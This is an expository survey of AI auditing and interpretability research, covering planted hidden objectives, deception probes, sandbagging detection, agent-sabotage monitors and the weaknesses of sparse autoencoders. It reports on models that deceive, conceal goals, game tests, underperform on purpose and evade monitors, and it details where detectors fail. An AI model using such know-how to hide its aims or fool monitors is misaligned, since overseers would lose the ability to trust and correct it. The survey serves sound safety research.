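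The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives a reason why inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, someone who had watched it form might still know what it does. But the account also says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that an explanation of why a model performs well might leave out scheming, because scheming need not contribute to performance.

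### Choosing a property to prove

All these methods need an exact definition of the property in question. "The largest number in the list" has one, so a theorem about it means what it appears to mean, but "honest" and "catastrophic" have no exact definition.

Wu and Hilton suggest defining a behavior by another model's judgment. To estimate how often a model writes buggy code, they would give its code to GPT-4, ask whether it has bugs, and count the answers that end in "YES". This definition is precise enough for mathematics, but it measures the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug. If GPT-4 overlooked the kind of security holes Model B writes, the estimate could be accurate and close to zero while Model B remained dangerous. ARC's catastrophe detector has the same weakness, because a model more capable than the detector might find ways to fool it.

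The inputs also need a definition, but nobody has a formula for what users will type. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input that could occur in real use. Those inputs could in principle include the cues that trigger a deceptive model's harmful behavior. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would then have to be so strict that a model could not meet it by accident.

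Honesty is harder still to define, since a definition would have to settle what a model believes and perhaps what it intends. Researchers could instead prove that a lie-detecting probe's reading stays low on every input. That would be a theorem about the probe, and most of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested did not reliably track truth. According to ARC's personal account, the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

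Some properties are easy to define, such as never producing a certain word. But Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single-token output could simply filter it out.

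## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

If researchers inspect a released model and find no hidden objective, they usually can't tell whether the model has none or their method missed it. Planted faults avoid this problem. Researchers train a specific fault into a model, give the model to people or programs without revealing the fault, and count how often they find it. They also count false alarms, because a method that flagged every model as faulty would never miss a fault. Researchers call these deliberately faulty models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

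### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. Reward models are networks that score another model's responses during training.

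According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the design, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. The model also acted on preferences left out of this further training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count this among the best evidence that a model with a planted fault has acquired a goal and not just a set of habits.

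*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the data and unusual ways of prompting the model. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game could not show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

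### Weights or training data

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one by Bricken and colleagues (2025), in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the audited model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that did not include the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as an indirect way to search for the text that revealed the fault. That would be of little use to a developer, who can search the training data directly.

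Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of access. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, and an SAE, both on general text that never mentioned the Oxford study. An auditing agent could always talk to the model with the planted fault. In some runs it also had the NLA, the SAE or a tool for searching the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

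Agents with the NLA could win without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the data. It didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because a simple search there found the invented documents almost immediately. These agents did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages and missed the documents. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

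In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, ran the NLA on that response and read a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The agent had already seen the odd behavior in conversation and learned the reason for it from the NLA. Across all runs, agents with the NLA did not find significantly more odd habits than agents without it.

Two choices may have made the task easier than a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but never reward models. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals counted toward a win. That seems fair, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes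 the scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A single model with a planted fault can show that a method sometimes works, but not how often. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is flattering every user, and another is subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behavior in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behavior. They also trained the models not to confess, using a stronger and a weaker method.

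The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning that they use only a model's inputs and outputs:

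| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |

These tools worked well only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of the three tools did better than chat alone.

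Tools that read or change activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the model had learned its fault. On models trained on invented documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, while text completion reached 86.6 percent. On models trained on example conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

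Averages can hide cases where a tool is very useful. One planted model criticized AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it showed features related to regulation and the agent began asking about policy. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14, but text completion and prefilling each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who seemed to work at Anthropic. No internal tool helped there, while user sampling exposed it in up to 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept generating users from Anthropic.

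### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone but did not help the agent, partly because the agent often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models toward honesty can elicit confessions, but these were often to faults the models did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent, well below its rate with chat alone.

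The agent could also have the right clue and not understand its significance. One model with a planted fault cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew the fault would recognize these features as relevant, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

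The agent also misread accurate summaries of the models' conversations, so this last problem is not limited to interpretability. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with every tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a tool by whether an expert who already knows the answer can see it in the output.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) found that black-box methods had very little success detecting models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Probes were more promising but prone to error. Further training on a single worked example restored full performance every time, but it also improved models without the planted fault, so it worked better for removing the fault than for detecting it.

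### Probes for lies

Auditors look for an unknown fault, whereas a deception probe checks every reply for one kind of fault. The best-known result comes from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios in which a model concealed something. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones.

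Cooney and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the method as described used one average score per response. After they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent.

Even the corrected rate could be useful, but its value depends on how common lies are. If 1,000 of a million responses were lies, the probe would catch 732 of them and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if a more laborious check follows each alarm, but an alarm alone would not be enough to accuse a model of lying.

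Cooney and colleagues also tested this probe and three other detectors on less familiar lies. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior, reason about it in the chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One type of model treats the user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée", but denies knowing the user's gender if asked.

They scored the detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The first column below shows median scores for models prompted to lie, and the second shows scores for the 13 trained models.

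| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe, read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

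To find out why the probes did worse, the researchers used a prompt to give an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender. The older probe still scored close to chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been trained to keep the secret. The new probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the secret into the model had made it harder to detect.

### The same denial, true and false

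Several months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better on most of the same types of model. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, on about 163,000 conversations. In almost all of them, the text itself shows whether the last reply is false, so someone can label them without knowing what a particular model believes.

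Their most striking test used two planted models that both deny having a certain goal, which only one of them has. With the chain of thought removed, a reader cannot tell from the conversations which model has the goal. A probe of the models' activations flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones. A clean behavioral record is worthless in this situation, according to the likelihood argument, but the activations did contain evidence of which model had the goal.

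However, much of this evidence was also available from the models' outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". They scored this method and the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Across eight models with planted faults, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. A user who sees only the final "Yes" would miss the signal, but an auditor who can see the output probabilities can use it without access to activations.

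A model may also have a hidden goal only in some circumstances. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. The model denied having this goal to both groups. The probe caught 94 percent of the denials to business customers but only 2 percent of those to free users. They suggest that the model, in its role as a free assistant, may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. In that case the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who inspects the model only in that role will miss the goal. Auditors who read activations therefore still need to find inputs that bring out the fault.

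Monitoring was more successful in practice. In one set of tests, agents were given an ordinary task and secret instructions to also do something harmful. Probes separated harmful steps from innocent ones slightly better than text monitors, which are language models that read the agents' actions, and used a fraction of the computation. The advantage was larger when fewer false alarms were allowed. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe on one large agent flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main text monitor. But the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, and those built on some leading commercial models did poorly because the providers blocked many of the requests.

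### What internal access added

The studies that compared both kinds of evidence used different measures, so the comparisons in this table hold only within a row.

| Task | Measure | Best behavioral method | Internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a hidden behavior (the easiest models in AuditBench) | Success rate | 86.6%, text completion | 46.9%, average of five tools |
| Detect trained lies (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 0.82, reading the chain of thought | 0.65, best probe |
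| Detect false denials of a goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Median AUROC | 0.913, output probabilities | 0.908, probe |
| Detect sabotage by agents (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.977, reading actions | 0.987, probe |

Internal methods also clearly beat behavioral ones in the NLA audits without training data and in the AI Security Institute's search for deliberate underperformance. In both cases, the outputs auditors could examine did not reveal the fact they needed. In the NLA audits, they could see the chocolate in the recipes but not the reason for it, and in the Institute's search, they saw a weak test result that looked like a real lack of ability.

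When a fault showed up in what a model wrote, the best behavioral method usually did at least as well as the internal ones. Internal evidence is still worth having because some of the strongest behavioral methods depend on an openness that models could lose. Reading the chain of thought works only while models write down what they are thinking, and output probabilities are informative only if training has not taught the model to hide the signal there too. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether probes would still work after equally intensive training against them.

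The comparison also provides little evidence about internal explanations in the strict sense. A probe's score, an SAE feature and an NLA's description are all signals, and none of these auditors won by tracing how a planted fault produces its effects through the network. The auditors using NLAs came closest, since they identified a cause of the behavior, but they read about it in a description rather than working out the mechanism.

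### Are planted faults easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on a single subject, which is unlike ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the training had been about. An agent given this information identified the subject far better than agents with only black-box access. But the traces were strong enough to mask those of ordinary chat training, and the paper concludes that their strength is artificial.

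In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the training method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a tendency to mention submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. In the most realistic method, they added the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

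Activation oracles identified the planted quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average, but only 10.8 percent of the time in models trained by the realistic method. The average was 16.3 percent in models that had learned a quirk from the answers of another model with a planted quirk. If false alarms are negligible, a scan that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − 0.411, or about 0.59, at the 41.1 percent rate and by about 0.89 at the 10.8 percent rate. A clean scan can therefore be modest evidence against a fault or almost none, depending on how the fault got there, and an auditor of a real model would not know which figure to use.

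These models were small, with about a billion parameters, and a preference for submarines is very different from a plan to deceive. The results were also mixed. Mixing unrelated material into the training data is often suggested as a way to make planted faults more realistic. It made the quirks harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

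Training a fault into a model can also damage the model in unrelated ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that models with similar rates of the planted behavior can differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. A method that works on a damaged model may not work on a healthy one.

### Are they the right kind of fault?

A planted fault might also be a different kind of fault from a natural one. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence by reflex. Neither is a lie in the sense of saying something the model believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be at fault, or the model may not have been lying.

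Verifying the belief first would require a way of detecting it. Researchers can therefore confirm only lies that some method already exposes in some setting, so the tests leave out lies that no current method can expose. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and conclude that current detectors may contribute to an audit but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

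A dangerous model might not be lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that hides a harmful aim with one that learned to regard its aim as right. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96 percent of the time and the second only 21 percent, less often than it flagged the honest original. A deception probe is therefore a poor way to look for the second kind of model, even if it detects lies accurately. Nobody knows which kind would result if a harmful aim arose in ordinary training.

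One reasonable reply to these objections is that real faults could be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. The AI Security Institute points out that a model that set out to deceive would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which the models in which it planted faults did not do. Investigators could try to detect that reasoning too. Researchers can also plant more varied faults, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. If a tool found a fault however researchers planted it, there would be much better reason to think it would work on natural faults.

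It also helps to test tools on faults that researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on 90 such questions. Every type of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is good evidence that probes trained on artificial lies can detect some lies that come from a company's ordinary training. However, the test was made easier by excluding answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. Claude Haiku 4.5 also labeled the answers from their text, so in this case an outside model that did not share the censorship could catch the lies without seeing any activations.

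## Experiments in which interpretability failed or misled

Researchers can plant a fault to test whether a tool finds it. They can also test whether the tool produces an explanation for a network that has learned nothing, as several popular tools do.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scans in a way that was common at the time. The analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance matches, and it found some where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Someone who runs 10,000 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level can expect about 500 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in interpretability and argues that many of them have deeper causes than a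 missing correction.

One of its experiments used BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained a probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They calculated

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1),

where k is the number of random copies on which the probe did at least as well as on the real BERT. A small p suggests that the real network contains something the random ones lack. On every layer of the real BERT, the probe did much better than guessing, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on the random copies. The likely reason is that a random network still passes on traces of the words it receives, and a word like "awful" gives a review away.

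Some findings remained under this kind of control. Earlier research had suggested that language models contain a rough map of the world, because probes can recover a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In Pythia-160m, a small model, a probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation in location before any layer had processed the name. Passing the names through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The probe did better with trained layers than with random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the model had learned some geography, but much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

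Deception probes need the same control. If a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, it is probably detecting the words of the conversation, which a person could read.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model write an explanation based on the texts that activated it most, then tested how well a model could use that explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts also activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

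These explanations often correctly described when a feature was active. One feature from a random network was active on the word "papers" and another on "small". When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with new random noise each time it appeared, removing any consistent trace of the word, the scores fell to near chance. A high score therefore shows that a feature's activity is easy to describe, but not that the network learned anything.

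Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each SAE feature, and found a difference between trained and random networks that the usual score had missed. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE but not the language model. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another, training could move them only a limited distance from those values. In a third, training could not change which activation patterns each feature responded to. All three did nearly as well on the standard scores as SAEs trained without these restrictions, though they should have done badly if those scores measure how well an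 SAE has learned a model's concepts.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose themselves. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best found 43 percent. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. An SAE might therefore miss a hidden objective if it affects the activations only on rare inputs.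 But the design matters a great deal. When every direction was equally common, the best design found 99.9 percent of them, while the other three found almost none.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

If nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found the right concepts, researchers can still test whether it helps with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for one such task, detecting harmful user requests.

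The experiment used the model Gemma 2 9B and a deliberately difficult task. It included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as those asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The detectors trained on 4,046 examples. The main test had 3,850 examples from different sources, with different jailbreaks and tricks.

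A plain linear probe was almost perfect on this test, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples properly. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new examples. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

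The SAE had lost information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the new examples than one trained on the original activations. Further training the SAE on chat conversations reduced this gap only to 0.039.

The SAE did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. An early version had questions only among the harmless examples, and the researchers noticed this because one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. They then removed such differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE.

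Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same beyond harmful requests, across 113 tasks that included recognizing whether a headline had run on the front page and whether an address was in Manhattan. They imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe on each task and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the final results. With plenty of data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

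Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs might do better when data were poor. They tried training sets that had as few as two examples, had one answer much more common than the other, or had up to half the labels randomly flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

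The researchers also looked for other uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), such as finding mistakes in a dataset, and found that simpler methods could do the same. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results kept fooling them until they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A safety team that tests an interpretability tool without such a comparison could easily be fooled in the same way.

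The DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still thinks they are useful for exploring unexplained behavior. The change was part of a broader turn to what the team's leader, Neel Nanda, calls pragmatic interpretability (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). Nanda says the team used to judge SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations in an interpretable way, and learned little from this. It now starts from a safety goal, such as stopping a model from recognizing tests, and picks a measurable task on today's models that should show progress toward that goal. By this standard, Nanda thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and steering work better.

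The probes that won these comparisons also read activations. The results are therefore evidence against one way of dividing a network into concepts, but they also suggest that internal signals can be accurate and take little compute. They give less support to internal explanations, because a probe provides a signal without explaining it.

### Are the examples really deceptive?

Harmful requests are fairly easy to label, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deception is much harder. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To measure how well a detector finds it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the necessary examples do not yet exist.

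A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably deceives by something like instinct, as an opossum does when it plays dead, rather than by reasoning about what its target will think, as a poker player does when bluffing. A detector of strategic deception might therefore be right to ignore it.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications, and a second copy of the model decided on them using only the summaries. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language. The monitor did not catch this, but the transcripts alone do not show whether the model planned to hide something or had learned a habit that training happened to reward.

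Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, because chatbots rarely deceive otherwise. The model may then be role-playing, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying, or it may believe something different in the new context.

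Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around these problems. For instance, researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, or label examples by reading the chain of thought. They think the chain of thought is a sound basis for labels with current models, but that this may change. They expect each approach to help, but do not think they are enough.

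The difficulty also affects behavioral detectors, such as asking a model whether it just lied. But it is a particular problem for interpretability, because detecting strategic deception is one of the main reasons people give for needing it. Good results on role-play or trained reflexes might not carry over to strategic deception.

Researchers can get better labels for deception by changing what the target knows and seeing whether the deceiver adapts. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, that is some evidence of habit rather than deception. Researchers can run similar experiments on language models by changing the prompt. They need these behavioral experiments before they can say what a deception probe has detected.

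Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods matching directions or circuits in a network with beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to show that a model has such states. They want interpretability to rest on studies that severely test how a model behaves across many realistic contexts. Internal tools would be part of these studies but would not replace them.

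This argument persuasively explains what gives an internal reading its meaning. A direction in a network is a list of numbers, and researchers call it "deception" because of what the model does when that direction is active. But the reading may still tell them something that the model's behavior in a particular case does not. People calibrated the first thermometers against things they already knew were hot or cold, then used them to measure differences too small to feel. A deception probe could be useful in the same way if its readings meant the same thing when a model was hiding something. Researchers would need behavioral studies to establish that too, which is difficult without confirmed cases of successful concealment.

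### Invented details

Activation verbalizers, which describe activations in words, can also produce fluent descriptions that are false. To study how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged whether they were true.

The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training even though its descriptions captured the original activations better. More training of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

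The descriptions' claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than their claims about specific details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes and repeated claims.

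Another test measured how much worse the reconstructed activation became when individual claims were deleted. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The claims that matter for safety are about what the model is thinking, such as that it suspects a test. Researchers cannot check these the same way, and their error rate could be higher or lower. Repetition may also be a weaker safeguard for them, because a verbalizer that tends to report suspicion that isn't there could do so at every token.

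### An isolated demand for rigor

These failures bear on a common argument for interpretability, which is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give testers the answers they wanted, but faking its internal computations would presumably be much harder. Some people conclude that only interpretability can reliably show whether such a model is safe.

Nanda once believed that behavioral testing should be rejected because a deceptive model could defeat it. In May 2025, he called this argument an isolated demand for rigor, meaning that its proponents hold behavioral testing to a strict standard without checking whether interpretability would meet it.

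Nanda doubts that interpretability could reliably rule out deception, even if models never tried to disguise their internal states. The tools make errors, and it is extremely hard to prove that something is absent. It is unclear whether researchers could rule out a deception circuit by understanding 99 percent of a model or would need to understand 99.99 percent. Nanda also thinks people underrate what testers can do without looking inside a model. They can edit its chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded that it is not in a test, or question many copies that cannot coordinate their answers and look for inconsistencies.

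Nanda expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither approach will make people highly confident that an AI far more capable than humans is safe. He recommends combining them and accepting that the result will still be unreliable. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems did the research, since they might make discoveries he cannot foresee.

The argument is a good objection to treating an internal inspection as proof, but it does not show that internal and behavioral evidence are equally weak. If a model recognizes every test, even a poor internal tool might provide a little evidence about its safety, while more tests of the same kind would provide none. Developers also train their models hard to give answers that sound good. A real model's answers may therefore reveal less than those of a research model with a planted fault, and its activations may be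 more reliable by comparison.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends scaling down the whole field. It compares AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could compress them into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Any explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

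The article also criticizes the field's track record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers worked for months to find the components involved in one task. Those components explained the model's behavior less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The compression objection is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviors. Model B's rule about 2024 is unusual, but it can be stated in one sentence once somebody has found it. The objection is strong again when a developer claims that no such rule exists, because that claim depends on everything the explanation left out.

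AI Frontiers also supports using internal evidence. It favors representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. Like Nanda, it is more optimistic about fairly simple measurements and interventions than about reverse-engineering the network.

### When two imperfect methods are better than one

An unreliable internal check can still be valuable if it catches models that behavioral tests miss. The chance that a dangerous model escapes both is

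P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(internal check misses | tests miss).

Suppose that tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and an internal check misses 60 percent. If the errors are independent, only 6 percent go undetected. If the check misses every model that the tests miss, 10 percent go undetected and the check adds nothing. A tool's overall miss rate alone is therefore not enough to determine its value.

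Current evidence suggests that behavioral testing and interpretability at least sometimes fail in the same cases. For example, an auditor of the Bird Labs model who posed only as a free user would have missed its goal both in conversation and with the probe. But an SAE helped AuditBench's agent expose the model that criticized AI regulation, which chat alone had almost never revealed.

### Checking a reading by intervention

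Interventions offer some protection against explanations that merely sound right. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that training would reward even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there, turned the change into a steering direction and applied it at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer.

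Researchers can miss a component's effect if they choose the wrong intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system with two components that each copy the input, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off one component changes nothing, because the other still carries the input to the output. A researcher who tried this with each component in turn might conclude that neither matters. Setting one component to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the component has an effect. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will reveal a backup route like this.

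### What better tools could fix

Some of these failures come from poor experimental practice, and researchers can already avoid them by running the tool on random networks, comparing it with a simple probe and reporting how uncertain the result is. Many such controls need little compute and do not require retraining the model.

Other failures come from the design of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and might be avoided by analyzing neurons instead. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. If neurons turn out to be easier to interpret than they seemed, researchers could study them directly, without losing information by reconstructing activations from a dictionary. They would still need to check their results against random networks, which also have neurons.

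It is less clear whether better tools would stop verbalizers from inventing details. Training could penalize false claims about the text, which are easy to check, but this might teach the verbalizer to be accurate only about the text. Penalizing false claims about the model's thoughts would be much harder, because researchers would need to know what the model was thinking.

Two problems would remain even with better tools: several explanations may fit the same evidence, and searching part of a network cannot establish that something is absent from the whole. Researchers can run richer experiments to help rule out competing explanations, and they can search more of the network, but they may not know when they have done enough.

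The lack of confirmed examples of strategic deception may be temporary. If investigators caught a model deceiving people in real use and established why, they could test their detectors on that case. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also suggest that current models may not have beliefs and goals definite enough for there always to be a right answer about whether a model is being deceptive. Where there is no right answer, neither better probes nor better behavioral tests could provide one.

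## Inspecting frontier models before release

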